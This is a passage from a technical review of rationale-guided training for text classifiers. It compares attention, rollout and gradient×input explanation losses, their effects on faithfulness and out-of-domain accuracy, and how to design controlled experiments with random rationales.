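In a two-layer model, attention can match a rationale perfectly while the prediction depends on something else. Suppose the rationale is "riveting". In layer 2, the classification token puts all its attention on that position, so top-layer attention is 1 for "riveting" and 0 for every other word. In layer 1, however, the position of "riveting" put 0.9 of its attention on the lead actor's name and 0.1 on itself. If the vectors are of similar size, the classification head mostly receives information about the actor.

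Rollout shows part of this. It gives half the weight in each layer to the residual connection, so in layer 1 the position of "riveting" takes 0.45 of its content from the name and 0.55 from itself. In layer 2, the classification token takes half of its content from that position and half from its own earlier vector. If that earlier vector contains nothing from other words, the rollout score is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 for the name and 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 for "riveting". The name therefore gets 45 per cent of the word salience. Because the attention in layer 2 is already ideal, training can reduce this share only by changing layer 1.

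Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with derivatives. Rollout at one layer depends on rollout at the layer below, so the gradient of a rollout loss includes a term for the attention weights in every lower layer. The gradient of a loss on top-layer attention has no such term. That loss can still change the lower layers, because the top layer computes its attention weights from their vectors. But the lower layers can satisfy it by labeling the marked positions so that the top layer attends to them, while still mixing in information from the other words. That information can also reach the top through the classification token's residual connection, which carries forward whatever the token collected in lower layers.

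The results for individual layers are consistent with this explanation. Each cell lists the AUC for attention in that layer, followed by the AUC for DecompX. Layer 11 is the top layer.

| Layer | No guide | Attention, joint | Attention, constrained | Rollout, constrained | Gradient×input, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 / 35 | 37 / 35 | 37 / 35 | 66 / 58 | 45 / 39 |
| 4 | 30 / 37 | 30 / 37 | 29 / 37 | 80 / 79 | 34 / 44 |
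| 8 | 31 / 45 | 32 / 44 | 35 / 44 | 75 / 83 | 57 / 59 |
| 10 | 37 / 53 | 45 / 54 | 60 / 53 | 73 / 82 | 65 / 63 |
| 11 | 36 / 57 | 79 / 58 | 88 / 57 | 63 / 81 | 64 / 65 |

Guiding attention had almost no effect on layers 0 to 8. It raised the attention score in layer 10 from 37 to 60, but that layer's DecompX score stayed at 53. Attention in a neighbouring layer can therefore improve without any sign that the words' contributions have changed. Guiding rollout raised both the attention and DecompX scores from the first layer onwards. Guiding gradient×input raised the DecompX scores modestly, with the largest increase around layer 8.

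### The cost in F1

The constraints that changed the unguided methods also made the models worse at classification. The table gives mean F1 in per cent. All the test sets except SST are out-of-domain, meaning they come from a different source than the training sentences. The Movies dataset contains full reviews averaging 786 tokens, while SST sentences average about 25.

| Guide | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
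|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, joint | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Gradient×input, joint | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Gradient×input, constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

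Joint training with attention gave the best average on Movies, 93.1, although the model relied no more on marked words when measured with DecompX. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fewer bad runs, as the standard deviation across the 15 models fell from 4.4 to 2.4. They do not establish why the attention loss has this effect, and they did not run the shuffled-rationale control that Stacey and colleagues used to show that their own gains depended on marking the right words. An attention loss may help a model simply by teaching it to recognise opinion words as a side task.

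Some of the fall from 91.0 to 75.8 under the gradient×input constraint may come from unstable training rather than from relying on the marked words. Only about one random start in three reduced both losses, so the researchers had to train extra models to obtain 15. Even among these, the standard deviation on Movies was 15.1. The rollout models trained more reliably and their scores fell less, by about 3 points on SST and between 1 and 3 elsewhere.

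A more basic reason for the lower F1 could be that the rationales omit words the model needs. Ferreira and colleagues did not test this, though they asked how much reliance on marked words is desirable. They also looked for a way to pick the models that would do best on new data. Neither F1 nor agreement with the rationales on SST predicted a model's F1 on the other datasets, and agreement measured on those datasets predicted it no better.

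### Reach through the layers matters more than the family

Rollout consists entirely of attention weights, yet it behaved like gradient×input. Joint training barely changed either signal, and under a strict constraint both affected the unguided methods and lowered F1. Top-layer attention did the opposite in all three respects. Whether a signal covers one layer or all of them therefore explains these results better than whether it comes from attention or gradients. A developer who prefers attention because it avoids differentiating twice could constrain rollout instead of top-layer attention, but would have to compute and store the attention weights of every layer.

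However, the comparison includes only one local signal, which is not a gradient. One could test whether reach is the cause by constraining gradient×input at the last layer, where Harkare and colleagues computed it, and then running DecompX.

Global signals can also miss part of what a word contributes. In the two-layer example, training could reduce the attention to the actor's name in layer 1 from 0.9 to 0.1 while making the name's vector nine times as long. The name would contribute as much as before, but its rollout would fall sharply because rollout does not include vector lengths. The rollout constraint raised the rollout score by 61 points but the DecompX scores by only 18 to 24, so much of the improvement did not carry over to DecompX.

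The attention loss was also easier to satisfy because Ferreira and colleagues, following earlier work, multiplied the attention weights by 100 and applied softmax again before comparing them with the target. In a 20-word sentence where eight marked words get 0.08 each and twelve unmarked words get 0.03 each, the unmarked words have 36 per cent of the attention, but only 1 per cent after rescaling. The AUC is a perfect 100 because it depends only on the order of the weights. A model can therefore meet this constraint with a modest shift in its weights, which may have contributed to the lack of any wider effect. A loss on the original weights would require a larger shift, though it would still leave the lower layers unconstrained.

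The study covers one pretrained model and one task, sentiment classification. Its out-of-domain rationales come from the Movies dataset and the 50 Yelp reviews, whose rationales a language model drafted and the researchers corrected. ALTI and DecompX could not run on the long Movies reviews. Both methods also give only estimates, because there is no exact way to divide a non-linear step's output among the words that went into it. Ferreira and colleagues tested the methods' faithfulness only on ordinary models, so DecompX could be less accurate on a model trained with a constraint. They did not compare how the ordinary and guided models respond to changes in the input words, which would have tested reliance without an attribution method.

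### A small effect from a rationale head

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, also used scoring methods that had not guided the model, but to check a different kind of training. They gave RoBERTa a second output, a rationale head, which predicts whether people marked each token. They trained the model on HateXplain and then scored the words with integrated gradients and SHAP. The rationale head raised AUPRC from 0.55 to 0.58 with integrated gradients and from 0.47 to 0.50 with SHAP.

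A gradient method and a method that hides words both show the gain, so it is less likely to be an artefact of either. But the gain is small, and the paper reports an accuracy for ordinary RoBERTa on this task of 0.692 in one comparison and 0.748 in another, so differences of 0.03 need confirmation. Talukdar and colleagues advise reporting results from several attribution methods, because the two they used ranked the models in the same order but gave different values for each.

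### A procedure for checking a trained model

A developer can apply the same logic to a new classifier in five steps:

1. Train several ordinary models and several constrained ones, varying only the random start within each group. The differences among the ordinary models show how much word salience varies by chance.
2. Measure the guided signal on texts that were not in the training data. If its agreement with the rationales has hardly risen, the loss was not enforced, and the remaining steps can say little about the signal.
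3. Score both groups with at least one global method that does not share the guide's ingredients. After constraining attention, integrated gradients or word removal are better choices than ALTI, which contains attention weights. After constraining gradients, use DecompX or word removal.
4. Repeat the comparison at several layers. A change confined to the constrained layer suggests that the model is still using unmarked words further down.
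5. Edit the words in the text and compare how the predictions of the two groups change.

The last step is the most direct because it tests the prediction itself. Swapping one actor's name for another keeps the sentence natural, whereas deleting words may change the prediction for unrelated reasons. Removal scores such as sufficiency are still a useful supplement, although Kamp and colleagues find that sufficiency gives limited insight into how rationales affect a model's performance.

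Raw probabilities can mislead here if the constraint has made the model less confident. The made-up example below gives the probability of the correct label for a favourable review, with the log-odds in brackets.

| | Ordinary model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.98 (3.89) | 0.70 (0.85) |
| Actor's name swapped | 0.95 (2.94) | 0.60 (0.41) |
| "Riveting" replaced by "watchable" | 0.88 (1.99) | 0.30 (−0.85) |

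In log-odds, swapping the name has half the effect of replacing "riveting" in the ordinary model but only about a quarter in the constrained one, so the constraint worked. The changes in probability alone would suggest that it had increased the reliance on the name, because the swap lowers the probability by 0.03 in the ordinary model and by 0.10 in the constrained one. Comparing an unmarked word with a marked word in the same model removes the effect of the difference in confidence between the two models.

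Editing a post can also help show whether a change in attention reflects a change in the words the model relies on, which a pair of heatmaps cannot establish. In one test post from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, the writer likened admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. In the constrained model, the guided head concentrated on the words of the comparison, and the probability of "hate speech" was 39 per cent, up from 7 per cent in the unconstrained model, though "offensive" remained the more likely label. The shift in attention may have contributed to the higher probability or merely accompanied it. One test is to replace "rabid foxes" with a harmless animal and make similar edits to many such posts. If these edits lower the log-odds of "hate speech" more in constrained models than in ordinary ones, across several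 random starts, the constrained models rely more on the words that people marked.

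## Checking the effect on accuracy

Developers usually constrain a model so that it will classify unfamiliar texts correctly. A model that relies on the marked words may still misclassify those texts, so developers also need to test its predictions. The usual test, accuracy on held-out texts from the training source, is poorly suited to checking this.

### Why held-out texts are a weak test

A shortcut can go unnoticed in held-out texts because it works there too, as the book-review test of Grunenwald and colleagues showed. Suppose the actor named in a film review and the reviewer's opinion words each point to the correct label in 90 per cent of the reviews on one website. A model that uses only the names and a model that uses only the opinion words will both score 90 per cent on held-out reviews from that site. On another site, where the names are unrelated to the label, the first model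 drops to 50 per cent.

An ordinary model would probably use both kinds of evidence, so a constraint that removes the names can lower held-out accuracy even when it works. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests constrained models in three other ways.

Researchers first test the model on new datasets for the same task. This test is the closest to real use, but it doesn't identify the cause of a gain. A model trained on single sentences may do badly on full reviews because they are long, and two collections of film reviews may share a shortcut.

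They also use contrast sets, in which people have edited test texts to change their meaning, for example from "big dog" to "small dog". The main score is consistency, the share of texts for which the model labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. If an edit changes the correct label, a model that ignores the edited words gives both versions the same label and gets one wrong, so it scores 50 per cent for accuracy on such pairs but zero for consistency.

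Functional tests use sentences built from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typos. A developer can write templates for a suspected shortcut, as Liu and Avci did for names of social groups.

### Gains on new datasets

Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird with explanation losses on gradient×input, top-layer attention and UNIREX, in which a trained component assigns the word scores. They paired each signal with each of six losses, including squared error, absolute error and the order loss of Huang and colleagues. They fixed λ at 1 and trained three models per combination. The table shows some of the results, using accuracy for the reviews and F1 for the sentence pairs. They trained the models on either SST or e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with rationales, and the columns for other datasets show out-of-domain results.

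| Signal and loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient×input, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient×input, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Attention, order loss | 94.9 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 76.8 | 50.7 |
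| UNIREX, absolute error | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

On SST, held-out accuracy for every combination was within a point of ordinary training, too close to distinguish good designs from bad ones. Out-of-domain results varied much more. Attention generally did best on reviews and gradient×input on sentence pairs. Absolute error was the best loss for reviews, but no loss was consistently best for sentence pairs.

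Many of these gains are uncertain because each combination was run only three times. The ordinary models had a standard deviation of 6.8 points on Movies, so the 5.7-point gain for gradient×input with absolute error has a standard error of about 4 points. With 15 runs of a similar model, Ferreira and colleagues found a gain of only 2.1 points on Movies for attention and almost none for gradient×input. The 9.1-point gain on MNLI from gradient×input with the order loss is better supported, with a standard error of about 3 points.

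The choice of λ may also matter. One of the six losses, the Huber loss, equals half the squared error when word scores lie between 0 and 1, as they do here, so comparing the two is the same as comparing one loss at two values of λ. With UNIREX, the two losses gave results that differed by 6 points on Movies.

On edited IMDb reviews, absolute error raised consistency from 73.9 per cent to 81.5 with gradient×input and 81.3 with attention. For sentence pairs, gradient×input with absolute error raised accuracy on the edited versions from 43.7 to 52.0 per cent, but consistency only from 16.8 to 17.5. The models got more of the edited pairs right but were not much better at tracking how an edit changes the answer.

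In the functional tests, gradient×input significantly lowered the failure rate with every loss except Huber, while attention gave mixed results. Attention's advantage on reviews therefore did not extend to the template sentences.

### Inconsistent gains across models

Kamp and colleagues tested whether such gains extend to other models and tasks. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo (110 to 160 million parameters) on six datasets, which covered sentiment, hate speech, sentence pairs, and detecting arguments, grammatical phrases and named entities. The explanation loss was the binary cross-entropy between the rationale and the last layer's attention weights. To compare tasks, they divided each constrained model's F1 by the ordinary model's, so a ratio above 1 is an improvement.

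The argument dataset allows a direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar topics, because one version tests on the training topics and the other on new ones.

| | Same topics, ordinary F1 | Same topics, ratio | New topics, ordinary F1 | New topics, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.808 | 1.01 | 0.692 | 1.14 |
| ModernBERT | 0.733 | 1.01 | 0.702 | 0.97 |
| Pythia | 0.741 | 0.93 | 0.712 | 0.93 |
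| GPT-Neo | 0.677 | 0.99 | 0.674 | 0.97 |

The constraint raised BERT's F1 on new topics to about 0.79, close to its F1 on familiar topics. None of the other three models improved on new topics.

Kamp and colleagues split some datasets into several tasks, giving 56 combinations of model and task. Average F1 improved in 27 of them, about as many as expected if the constraint made no difference. The confidence interval for the ratio of F1 with the constraint to F1 without it lay entirely above 1 in only 10 combinations, and they warn that intervals from three runs need caution. A high ratio can also reflect a weak starting point. The largest ratio was 1.22, for ModernBERT on hate speech, where F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.61, while ordinary BERT scored 0.66.

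The researchers had hoped that sufficiency would predict which rationales help. They measured it as the fall in the correct label's probability when the model sees only the words people marked. A small fall should mean that the rationales are informative and that training on them helps more. Across the six datasets, the correlation for BERT was in the expected direction but far from significant (−0.49, p = 0.33), and the other models showed little or no relationship.

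On individual texts, the largest falls mostly occurred with correct predictions, the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues expected. They take this as a sign that the score captures how context interacts with the rationale. But part of the pattern follows from arithmetic, because with two labels, the correct label's probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it starts above 0.5, which means the prediction was already correct.

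### Word lists and partial annotation

A word list may be enough to get some of the out-of-domain benefit. Joshi and colleagues combined two sentiment lexicons into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases, at least one of which appeared in 93 per cent of the SST training sentences. With gradient×input and absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.8 per cent using the list and 95.5 per cent using rationales for individual texts. With attention, it was 94.3 per cent using the list and 96.2 per cent using individual rationales. But when the rationales came from the list, only attention with absolute error had a lower failure rate than ordinary training in the functional tests. Joshi and colleagues suspect that relying on a general word list can keep a model from handling harder cases that require knowledge specific to the dataset.

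For hate speech, they used a list of group names that the model should ignore and treated all other words as important. They trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum and used the same sum of false positive differences as Liu and Avci. On posts from another platform, Gab, the order loss reduced this sum from 1.09 to 0.59, while the other four losses raised it to between 1.36 and 1.84. A strict loss trains the model to give high salience to every word outside the list, however trivial, whereas the order loss only requires those words to have higher salience than the group names.

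Annotating more texts did not reliably help. The table shows results for gradient×input with absolute error when only some SST training sentences had rationales. Joshi and colleagues chose these sentences either at random or by where the ordinary model gave its top-ranked words the lowest salience.

| Share with rationales | Movies accuracy, random choice | Movies accuracy, low salience | IMDb consistency, random choice | IMDb consistency, low salience |
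|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 89.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| 5% | 92.4 | 96.5 | 76.1 | 81.6 |
| 15% | 86.2 | 95.3 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| 50% | 89.8 | 93.5 | 72.6 | 77.1 |
| 100% | 95.5 | 95.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 |

The model did worse when annotation rose from 5 to 50 per cent, which should not happen if the model had learned from the rationales which words matter. The decline may be chance, since each figure again averages only three runs. In the functional tests, only full annotation improved on ordinary training.

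Joshi and colleagues also compared how much rationales and labels help per hour of work. Crowd workers took an average of 110 seconds to mark a rationale and 141 seconds to label a text. Starting from 1,000 labelled texts, 30 minutes of marking rationales (16 rationales) helped about as much on average as 24 hours of labelling (615 new texts). It seems unlikely that 16 rationales could teach a model that much about sentiment, so the explanation loss may help for reasons unrelated to the words people marked.

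### Training with random rationales

An explanation loss restricts the model whatever its target, and many kinds of restriction can reduce overfitting. To separate this general effect from the value of the rationales, a developer can train other models with the same loss but random or shuffled rationales. If they improve as much as models trained with human rationales, the choice of words did not matter.

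Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They studied HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model so that its gradient-based scores favour the image regions people consider relevant. The usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that guesses from the question alone fails on the test set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

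| Regions in the target | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changed every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses helped by making the model forget which answers were common in training, as the fall in training accuracy suggests. On a dataset where the same answers are common in training and testing, both methods with relevant regions lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent. They then replaced the explanation loss with one that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. With this loss applied to 1 per cent of the training data, the model reached 48.9 per cent accuracy on the original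 test set.

Quintin's best guess, in his Alignment Forum review of this research, is smoothing. A loss with random targets may keep the gradients small, so the output changes less when the input changes slightly. He does not test this, but a developer could by training another group of models with an equal penalty on every word's gradient. Smoothing is a less natural explanation for a loss on attention weights, which add up to 1 whatever the size of the gradients.

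Human annotations can still matter if the training method makes better use of them. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines four losses. One aligns gradients with human annotations. The other three train the model to answer from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant regions, and to give unimportant regions little salience. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy on three datasets.

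| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random regions, no annotations | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| Combined losses, human annotations | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| Combined losses, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

Random annotations lowered accuracy below that of ordinary training on all three datasets, so the gains depended on what people had marked. The alignment loss alone gained 4.8 points on CLEVR-XAI, compared with 7.0 for the combination. Most of the earlier explanation losses that Ying and colleagues reimplemented did not beat the better of the two annotation-free baselines.

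Among text studies, Stacey and colleagues ran this control for attention on sentence pairs, and shuffled rationales reduced accuracy below that of ordinary training. Harkare and colleagues ran a related control for gradient×input by penalising random tokens, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. Joshi and colleagues and Kamp and colleagues compare mainly against ordinary training, so their gains may include a general effect of the loss.

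Ying and colleagues also asked whether measurements on familiar data could replace out-of-domain tests. Across their models on CLEVR-XAI, held-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with out-of-domain accuracy. Adding scores for how the models responded to important and unimportant regions did not improve predictions of out-of-domain accuracy. Held-out accuracy can therefore help compare models when it varies widely between them, but it cannot rank models that score the same, like most of those trained on SST. Agreement with human annotations could not replace out-of-domain tests either, because it was associated with correct answers only when the explanation was also faithful.

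### Planning the comparison

A useful experiment needs at least three groups of models: one trained with no explanation loss, one trained with random rationales, and one trained with human rationales. The made-up out-of-domain accuracies below show why all three are necessary.

| No explanation loss | Random rationales | Human rationales | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 74 | The gain comes from the words people marked. |
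| 70 | 74 | 74 | The gain comes from the general effect of the loss. |
| 70 | 72 | 74 | Each contributes about half. |
| 70 | 66 | 70 | The marked words only make up for the harm the loss does. |

Random rationales should resemble the real ones in everything except content. Shuffling the marks within each text preserves their number, and therefore how concentrated the attention target is. However, a model cannot learn to predict shuffled marks in new texts, so the explanation loss may stay higher and disrupt training more than it would with real rationales. For a word list, a better control is a random list of equally common words, which the model can learn to recognise.

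Each group needs the same range of λ values, for example 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, because the best value for human rationales may be too strong or too weak for random ones. A developer can choose λ on one out-of-domain dataset instead of by held-out accuracy, and keep the other out-of-domain datasets for the final test.

The number of random starts needed depends on how much the results vary between them. Ferreira and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.4 points for ordinary models on Movies. At that level, the difference between the averages of two groups of three models has a standard error of 3.6 points. With 15 models in each group, it is 1.6 points. A developer who can do only a few runs should therefore test fewer combinations of signal and loss, with more random starts for each.

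The final tests should include at least two new datasets, a contrast set and a set of templates for the suspected shortcut. If the training data contains an identifiable shortcut, such as an actor's name, the developer can also build a version of the test set in which the name points to the wrong label. An improvement on this version, without a similar improvement from random rationales, would be strong evidence that the marked words made the model rely less on the name.
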